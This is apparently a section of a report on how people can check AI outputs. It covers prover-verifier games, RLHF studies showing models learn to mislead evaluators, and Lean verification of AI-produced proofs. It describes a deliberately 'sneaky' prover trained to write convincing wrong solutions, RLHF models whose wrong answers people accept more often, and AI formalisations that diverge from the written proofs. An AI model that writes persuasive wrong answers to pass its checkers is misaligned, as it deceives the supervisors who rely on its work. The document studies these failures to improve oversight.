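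The documents were also unusually easy to reach. Warren and colleagues placed them one click away in the same window, whereas in earlier work they cite, people followed links to sources only 22–28% of the time. In a trial version that asked only whether a claim was true and set no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The team then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that participants would pay attention to the AI's output. A busy supervisor is likely to do the reverse, relying on the AI's output and ignoring the documents.

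*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to decide which AI outputs to send to a person. It tested 16 newer AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. A rule then either accepted the AI's answer or passed the case to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An AI's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much checking it needs, which also depends on whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

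## Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Critiques, opposing arguments and source passages are added to an existing output. Developers can also train the model to write outputs that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions to grade-school problems hard to follow. To prevent this, they added a much smaller model to the training and rewarded the first model for solutions that the smaller one could judge reliably. They hoped people would find those solutions easier to judge too.

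### Completeness and soundness

The prover is the model that writes a solution, and the verifier is the weaker model or person that judges it. Let x be a problem and z a proposed solution. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). Let correct(x, z) equal 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A prover h is checkable by a verifier v if two conditions hold:

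- Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s of the same kind as h, if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover always gets the right answer and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, even one that a similar model produced to fool it. A definition of checkability needs both, because a verifier could be sound by rejecting everything, or accept every correct solution by accepting everything.

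The soundness condition covers only provers "of the same kind", meaning models of the same size and design trained in similar ways. A verifier can therefore meet the condition and still be fooled by a more capable model. Real models never satisfy either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how close the models came.

The definition also covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a false step counts as correct. This is reasonable for school arithmetic, where false steps rarely lead to the right number, but it would be a poor standard for a mathematical proof, where every step must be valid.

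### One round of training

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The researchers split grade-school problems with known answers into two sets, so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem.

Each round begins by training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so that it learns to give the right one a higher score. In the first round, these solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds, including wrong solutions that they wrote to fool a verifier.

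Next, the researchers train the prover against this verifier. The prover is a single model with two roles, set by a prompt. It gets a reward for convincing solutions that are right when in the helpful role, and for convincing solutions that are wrong when in the sneaky role. The researchers then add its wrong solutions to the next verifier's training data and restart both models from their original state, so only the data carries over.

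In one problem, Tom and Jerry are painting 1,150 square feet of walls and splitting the cost. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and each pays $75. In a late round, the sneaky prover wrote a tidy solution that divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each pays $100. Apart from the division, every step follows. By contrast, a first-round solution to another problem added 45 and 90 to get 110, and then made several more errors that were just as obvious.

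To calculate the reward, the researchers have the prover write several solutions to a problem in the same role. They take the verifier's score for each and subtract the average, which gives a relative score V′. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the answer fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the answer doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or below.

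Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the paint problem. (In practice the verifier's scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

| Solution | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, answer $75 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Clear, answer $100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rambling, answer $75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Rambling, answer $20 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

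When the prover plays the helpful role, a rambling solution with the right answer receives less reward than a clear solution with the wrong one. This strongly pushes the prover to be convincing before anything else, though the ranking seems perverse.

The researchers also tried a stricter rule, under which a solution earned the verifier's score if its answer fitted the role and −2 if it didn't. Training went worse. They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developing different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any arithmetic. They trained a very small model to guess a solution's role, and under the strict rule it could do so throughout training. Under the rule they preferred, it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last. A verifier that learns style would be of little use against a wrong solution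 written in the helpful style.

### What the theorem proves

Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects this game to the definition of checkability. In the game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the prover then responds as well as it can in each role. They are in equilibrium when the verifier couldn't do better by committing to a different way of scoring, given how the prover would respond, and the prover couldn't do better either. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover satisfy completeness and soundness if and only if they are part of such an equilibrium.

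To see why, suppose the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover would use that solution, and the verifier would be penalized for the mistake. But the verifier could have avoided all such mistakes by scoring every solution correctly from the start, so it wasn't at an equilibrium. The helpful prover gets a higher reward for any right answer than for any wrong one, so it always gives a right answer, and a verifier that makes no mistakes accepts it.

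The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The prover can be any rule that assigns a solution to each problem, so the sneaky prover can find any misleading solution that exists. Every problem must have at least one right and one wrong solution. The reward must always favour a solution whose answer fits the prover's role over one whose answer doesn't, but the table shows that the rule that worked best in practice does not do this. The argument also needs a verifier that is able to score every solution correctly, although the game is needed because the verifier is weak. The theorem shows that the game has the right goal, but it doesn't guarantee that training two real models will reach it.

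### Results with people

To test whether people could judge the solutions, the researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were correct. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers were left with 15,983 verdicts.

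The prover trained only for correctness wrote increasingly long solutions because it solved each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors took longer to check them, and the contractors' accuracy fell most on the questions that the model often got wrong, where a supervisor's check matters most.

With checkability training, the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as before training, and it solved substantially more problems. Since half the solutions were wrong, the contractors could not have become more accurate just by accepting more of them. This is some of the best evidence so far that an aid can improve people's judgement when they already have all the information they need.

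But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A 20-point loss of accuracy can cancel out a large improvement in legibility. For example, a supervisor might misjudge 40% of both the correct and the incorrect solutions from the more accurate model, but only 20% of each from the more legible one.

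| Of 100 solutions | More accurate model | More legible model |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Right solutions accepted | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong solutions | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8 | 8 |

She makes half as many mistakes with the legible model, but she accepts as many right solutions and as many wrong ones as she does with the other model. She would accept fewer wrong solutions only if the legible model cut her error rate by more than half. The legible model may still be useful if she can send the solutions she rejects to someone else, because those solutions are much more likely to be wrong than the ones she rejects from the other model.

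### Sneaky solutions and the pilot study

The contractors in the main study judged only solutions written to be helpful or correct, so any errors were unintentional. The study therefore can't show whether people would reject wrong solutions from a model trying to fool them, as soundness requires.

The only evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues describe this pilot as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have improved with practice, which would have hidden some of the decline, or grown tired, which would have exaggerated it. But the direction of the result is plausible, since the sneaky prover was learning to make subtler mistakes. The method seems to produce a model that writes clearer solutions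 in one role and is better at deceiving people in the other, so developers would need to be confident that they were deploying it in the first role.

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers tested them with newly trained provers that played only the sneaky role. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth and last round. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a few kinds of attack.

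### Verifiers that are too weak or too strong

The training worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. In one solution, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and then gave a man's age in dollars. Perhaps the verifier was too weak to tell good solutions from bad ones and so couldn't give the prover useful guidance.

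A verifier as large as the prover failed differently. It did not become more robust from one round to the next, and the provers became accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. If better settings wouldn't fix them, developers must choose a verifier within a certain range of ability, and that range will change as the prover improves. A later section covers how aids fare as the capability gap grows.

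A more basic limit is that the method needs problems with known answers, because the researchers used the right answer to train the verifier and to calculate every reward. Open mathematical problems have no known answer. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many kinds of solved problem might also write legibly about unsolved ones, but they didn't test this, and they trained on only one dataset of fairly easy, standardised problems. The method also requires that people can put their reasons into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but few could write a justification that a stranger could check.

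### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate the legibility tax, because the prover had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text. Mathematicians, by contrast, usually work out an answer on scrap paper before writing it up. The researchers suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to rewrite the first model's working so that people can check it.

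Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and writes a new solution that must end with the solver's answer. The game has three players:

- The faithful translator earns a reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier.
- The sneaky translator, which knows the true answer, earns a reward for convincing the verifier of a different one.
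- The verifier earns a reward for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, from either translator.

This changes the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be right every time, while Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the answer when it is right. Their definition seems more natural, because a model that sometimes makes mistakes can still write solutions that are easy to check. They prove a theorem much like the earlier one, in which an equilibrium corresponds exactly to having a faithful translator, completeness and soundness.

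In the theoretical game, the faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and still gets a higher reward for being more convincing. It is then doing the same job as the sneaky translator, and only the verifier can prevent it from succeeding. In the experiments, Kim and Lee reduced this problem by penalizing the faithful translator more for a wrong answer the further its score rose above the average, but they needed the true answer to do so.

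They tested the method on grade-school problems with small, older models: Llama-2-7B for the solver and translators, and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier.

| Model | Right answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues did | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This only required copying a number, since the translator's instructions contained the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. The single prover also had no chance to work on the problem before writing its explanation, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score.

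Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter isn't always better. In that problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's number was 42, that today's was 3 × 42 = 126, and that the answer was 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator's final version contained the same two steps and gave the answer as 126.

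A person can easily supply the missing step in this problem, but in a long proof the missing step might be the one that doesn't work. The reward didn't discourage the omission, because it depended on the final answer and the verifier's score, and a verifier that can do the addition itself doesn't need it written out. To find out whether translation avoids the tax, someone would have to ask people to judge the solver's own working and both translators' versions, and count how many wrong answers they accepted in each case.

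### Programs split into parts that people can repair

Reorganising a solution without changing what it does can also make it easier to check. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems and then split each program into smaller functions, each with a description of its task. They ran both versions on the same tests and rejected any split that changed the results. People could therefore check that the two versions matched, at least for the cases that the tests covered.

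There are many ways to split a program, and some make it harder to understand. The researchers therefore measured how much each version helped someone who was actually repairing it. They called this its assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

where q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after t minutes of repair, and T is the length of the session. Say that a faulty program passes 40% of its tests. With one way of splitting it, a programmer fixes it completely after 20 minutes of an hour-long session, and its value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. With another, she needs 50 minutes, and the value is only 0.4 × 50 + 1 × 10 = 30.

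After each repair, the programmers also noted how the split had helped or hindered them. The researchers picked five pairs of better and worse splits and gave them to GPT-4 as examples, along with these comments. GPT-4 then criticised a first attempt at splitting a new program, wrote improved versions and chose the one it predicted would be most useful.

Thirty programmers spent a total of 177 hours on the research. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 problems that GPT-4's programs had failed to solve.

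| Programs fully repaired | Original version | Split version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Non-experts with the split version did slightly better than experts without it, though on 30 problems the difference is only two programs. With the split version, non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. It helped mostly on hard problems and very little on easy ones. The learned splits worked better than a simple rule that put every loop and condition in its own function.

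These effects are large, and they come from a task where people could read everything but struggled to follow it. In the same situation, critiques did not significantly help people choose between two programs. But every program in this test was faulty and programmers had to repair it, so they never had to decide whether to accept it. Someone who knows there is a bug will keep looking until she finds it, but if she only suspects one, she might stop too soon because the program is well organised.

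Wen and colleagues did test how well AI judges decide which programs to accept. Splitting the programs raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging GPT-4's programs from 6.1% to 22.4% on one set of problems, which is still very poor. They did not test programs with the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook.

In another test, people judged which of two splits would be more helpful, without repairing either program. They picked the better one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, after seeing the examples, was right 78.1% of the time. People's first impressions of an aid may therefore be very weak evidence of whether it helps them, which is a problem for any method that trains a model on those impressions.

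### Training for human approval

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As with CriticGPT, the model learns to score well with a second model that predicts people's ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model may learn to produce more wrong answers of that kind.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study that took 150 hours of people's time. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a QuALITY story, and could read the story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it. The researchers compared outputs from before and after the training without telling the judges which were which.

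Training raised approval of the models' outputs by 6 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved their accuracy. To measure false acceptance, the researchers looked only at problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
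| Stories, ratings of general chatbot replies | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People seemed to try at least as hard on the outputs written after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each of the three settings, so a few gullible participants can't explain the result.

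The researchers also trained models with a reward based on the true answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This result does not necessarily conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding about training for correctness alone, because a model's writing can become unreadable even if the model gains nothing from persuading people.

However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts serious doubt on the story results. The paper examined the code and found that the model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training, while the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The model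 that supplied the reward saw none of the story, so it couldn't tell whether an answer was right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the reward based on general chatbot ratings. With the original set-up, they got a similar result. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

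They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. It would give fewer wrong answers, but people might still find them more convincing than before. They also did not rerun the programming experiment. Its training set-up cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But most problems were complete, so the rise in false acceptances from 29.6% to 47.9% is probably the most reliable of the three.

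The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they left the information out deliberately, because people who judge AI outputs often lack the time or information to check them. The paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. It would be wrong to cite the story figures as the normal effect of RLHF. But a judge who can't check the answer is in the same position as a supervisor faced with an uncheckable output. The setup is less realistic in that the model being trained also lacked the story, since a highly capable AI would usually know more than its judge and could often earn approval by being right.

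Chandna and colleagues also don't dispute that training for approval can reward a model for misleading people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some independent evidence. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while several forms of misleading language also became more common. For instance, unverified claims rose by about 4% on questions about politics. These figures don't measure how many people believed what the model wrote, so they can't confirm the rise in false acceptances.

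Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of their game that resembles training for approval. The prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, whether its answer was right or wrong. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its solutions to train a new verifier. The prover generally took longer to learn to exploit later verifiers. The solutions did not become easier for people to judge, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot. Retraining the verifier on its past mistakes seems to have helped the verifier more than it helped people, and it required someone to know which solutions were wrong.

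## Machine-checked proofs: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

Kirchner and colleagues trained language models as verifiers, and a capable enough prover might fool any of them. Mathematicians can instead use an ordinary computer program that only applies fixed rules of logic. The program can't check a proof written in English, so it needs a formalisation, a translation of the statement and its proof into a language in which a computer can check each step.

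In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs about two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Both proofs came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Computers confirmed both results while mathematicians were still struggling to understand them.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. It might define a whole number n as odd if n = 2m + 1 for some whole number m, and then state that 3 is odd. To prove this, the author supplies m = 1, and Lean confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If the author supplies m = 2, Lean gets 5 and rejects the proof.

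Serious proofs need far more steps than anyone wants to write out, so authors use commands that search for the missing steps, or ask an AI to write the proof. This help doesn't have to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *The State of Lean* that anyone can also export a proof and check it independently.

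A supervisor therefore doesn't need to trust the author, just as she doesn't need to trust the stranger who says 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051. The kernel should reject a false proof from any prover, however capable, unless the kernel has a bug. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

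A supervisor learns much less when Lean rejects a proof than when it accepts one. Lean will reject a sound argument if the author has left out a detail that any mathematician could supply, and it cannot check an argument that nobody has formalised.

### What people still have to check

Someone has to check that the proof has no gaps. Authors can type "sorry" in place of a step, which lets them work on the rest of the proof first. They can also declare an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest author could declare the whole theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. An ordinary proof assumes nothing beyond three standard axioms.

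It is harder to check that the formal statement is the intended problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this as the crucial part of verification that people must still do. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example in which an AI translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean will accept a proof of the wrong sentence, because that sentence is also true.

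A reader would spot that mistake at once, but others are hidden in definitions. In another of their examples, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But the equation always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so no such n exists and the r in the remark is undefined. In Lean, the usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark without a warning.

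Something similar seems to have happened on a large scale in the spring of 2026. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions, theorems and the like). Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who read the code. For one book, the project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

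Meta's project had used other AIs to check whether the translations were faithful. The complaints cover only some of the 26 books, but they suggest that both Lean and the AI reviewers accepted wrong statements that experts quickly noticed. For a supervisor, these are false acceptances, even though Lean checked the proofs correctly.

How much people have to read depends on the number of statements and definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as Meta's library, but the theorem's statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a release that lists the exact name and location of each main result in the code. To check the translation into Lean, a reader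 has to compare twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, or blow-up, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official description of the prize problem lists four statements, A to D. Under A and B, which cover different settings, the motion always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

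OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's agents attacked all four statements. Researchers gave the statements to separate groups of agents, which ran on an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers later used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found a proof of statement C, which also proved D, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

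The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Reading one every ten seconds, without stopping, would take more than ten months. But a supervisor who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them all, because the validity of the Lean proof doesn't depend on how the agents found it.

She does need to read the statement closely. The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms that gets narrower and faster without limit, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. Statement C allows such a force, so the result answers the official question. It doesn't show that a fluid with no outside force can blow up, though someone who has only heard that "AI solved Navier–Stokes" might assume it does.

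Mathematicians complained to NPR that OpenAI's 166-page paper had taught them very little. People using AI for such work had similar complaints. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had a Lean-verified proof by August 22, but Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge had sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned a more elegant version, but felt they had to publish early after news of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop".

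### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

When a company publishes a paper together with a Lean proof, it is a mistake for readers to assume that the computer has checked the paper. Bastounis and colleagues show why, starting with a school-level example.

The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor is negative in that range. The researchers wrote a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. When x is 0, p(x) is 1 but this product is −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1.

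They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model's proof used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is now proved beyond reasonable doubt, but the written proof is still wrong. A supervisor who assumed that Lean had checked the written proof would accept a wrong output.

Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper is a real case in which the two versions differ. It concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is like a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operation called N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the function whose rate of change in that direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. If ‖G‖ᵣ stands for the largest size reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r, the paper claims that

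‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where C is a constant that depends on m but not on F. The closest result in the Lean code leads only to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅,

where K is another such constant. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F, and Lean needs five.

To see where the difference comes from, think of F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If r derivatives of F are under control, a wave of frequency k has a size of at most about (1 + |k|)⁻ʳ. Taking m derivatives of N⁻¹F multiplies that size by up to about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can multiply it by about |k| once more. What remains is

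- (1 + |k|)⁻³ in the paper, because (m + 4) − m − 1 = 3;
- (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ in Lean, because (m + 5) − m − 1 = 4.

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, so the sizes add up to a finite total whenever the power is greater than 2. Both versions therefore seem to work. The paper's is stronger, but Lean checked only the weaker one. Lean still proved the main theorem because F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, including a fifth.

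Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the velocity, while the Lean version also depends on a measure of how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. The two bounds are hard to compare. The two proofs also split the same expression in different ways, and the Lean proof avoids a theorem that the paper takes from the literature.

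If the formal statement is right, OpenAI's theorem is true. But Lean hasn't checked Lemma 8.6 as printed or the paper's argument, so people still have to. Either could be wrong even if the theorem is true. That doesn't mean the paper contains a mistake, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether it is correct.

This matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 for a function with only four extra derivatives, since she would be relying on a claim that no computer has checked. It also matters to anyone who wants to learn the method, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the fluid can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues add that wrong proofs in the literature could harm future AI systems that learn from it.

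Mismatches like these arise naturally from how AI systems formalise proofs. The AI writes a Lean version using the written proof as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the original, and if the original contains an error, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. This is a weaker claim than having formalised the whole argument, although Lemma 8.6 is also one of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, which seems right, but they go too far in suggesting that a Lean proof made this way may offer no confidence at all in the written argument. GPT-6 Astra could easily have proved the polynomial theorem without help, but it is much less likely to have proved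 the Navier–Stokes theorem unaided in 17 hours, since a stronger model had needed thousands of agents and 88 hours. The Lean proof therefore probably relied heavily on the paper's overall plan, which is some evidence that the plan is sound.

To find the mismatches, Bastounis and colleagues had to read the paper and the code side by side, expert work that they call delicate and very time-consuming. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6, it identified the fifth derivative in under four minutes and gave the relevant pages and lines of code. People could check its critique against those passages, but the researchers had already told it which lemma worried them.

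### Could an AI translate every proof faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate all mathematics faithfully. They extend the example of the textbook with the missing n by replacing the single equation x + y = n with an endless list of polynomial equations, each involving n and at least nine other unknowns. For each equation, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution, then makes the same harmless remark about r. A faithful translator should translate the remark if n exists and refuse if it doesn't.

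The translator must therefore know, for every equation on the list, whether n exists. A search can confirm that an equation has a solution by finding one, but if there is none, the search never ends. Earlier mathematicians had shown that any question about whether a computer program eventually stops can be turned into a question about whether such an equation has a solution. Deciding whether each possible program stops is known as the halting problem, and no program can do it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that deciding whether n exists is harder still, since even a machine that could solve the halting problem would fail on some of the equations.

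They then complicate the definition of n with longer chains of conditions such as "for every number there is another number such that". Each added condition makes the question harder, and there is no limit to how many can be added. They therefore claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

The result applies only to a translator that must handle every case in an infinite family without error, either by translating it or by declaring that translation is impossible. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes outputs "I don't know", though Bastounis and colleagues think a trustworthy one would have to do this often. A translator could also state the hidden assumption by writing "if such an n exists, then" before the remark, so that the reader would know what remained to be proved.

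This result gives no reason to think that a faithful translation of the Navier–Stokes paper is impossible, just as the halting problem has never prevented engineers from proving that a particular program stops. The examples from Meta and OpenAI are much better evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

One could instead discard the original paper and have an AI write a new one from the Lean proof. The new paper would be based on an argument that works, but someone would still have to check that the English matches the code, which is the same problem in the other direction. Mathematicians now face this problem with the Riemann Hypothesis.

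### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function. The points where this function equals zero control how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

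He did not release a human-readable proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits in his note that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He said the Lean code should settle any doubt.

The note also said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, Alpöge admitted that this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Whether the kernel accepts the code doesn't depend on the author's credibility, but mathematicians would normally be reluctant to spend time on a proof whose author didn't fully understand it, joked about its length and worked for a company with a financial interest in the news.

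Other people began checking the code immediately. Hindustan Times had expected the checking to take weeks, but it took about a day. On November 21, two organisations confirmed the result in a joint statement: the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

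Several mathematicians also published their own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports that all the files compiled without errors. The proof's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions or unfinished steps. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the same conclusion.

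A bug in Lean's kernel could still have let a false proof through, so the people checking the proof also ran it through other programs. Sutherland ran nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third program at first reached a computing limit on five of the files, but accepted them after he raised the limit. The joint statement adds that con-leche and a related program, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

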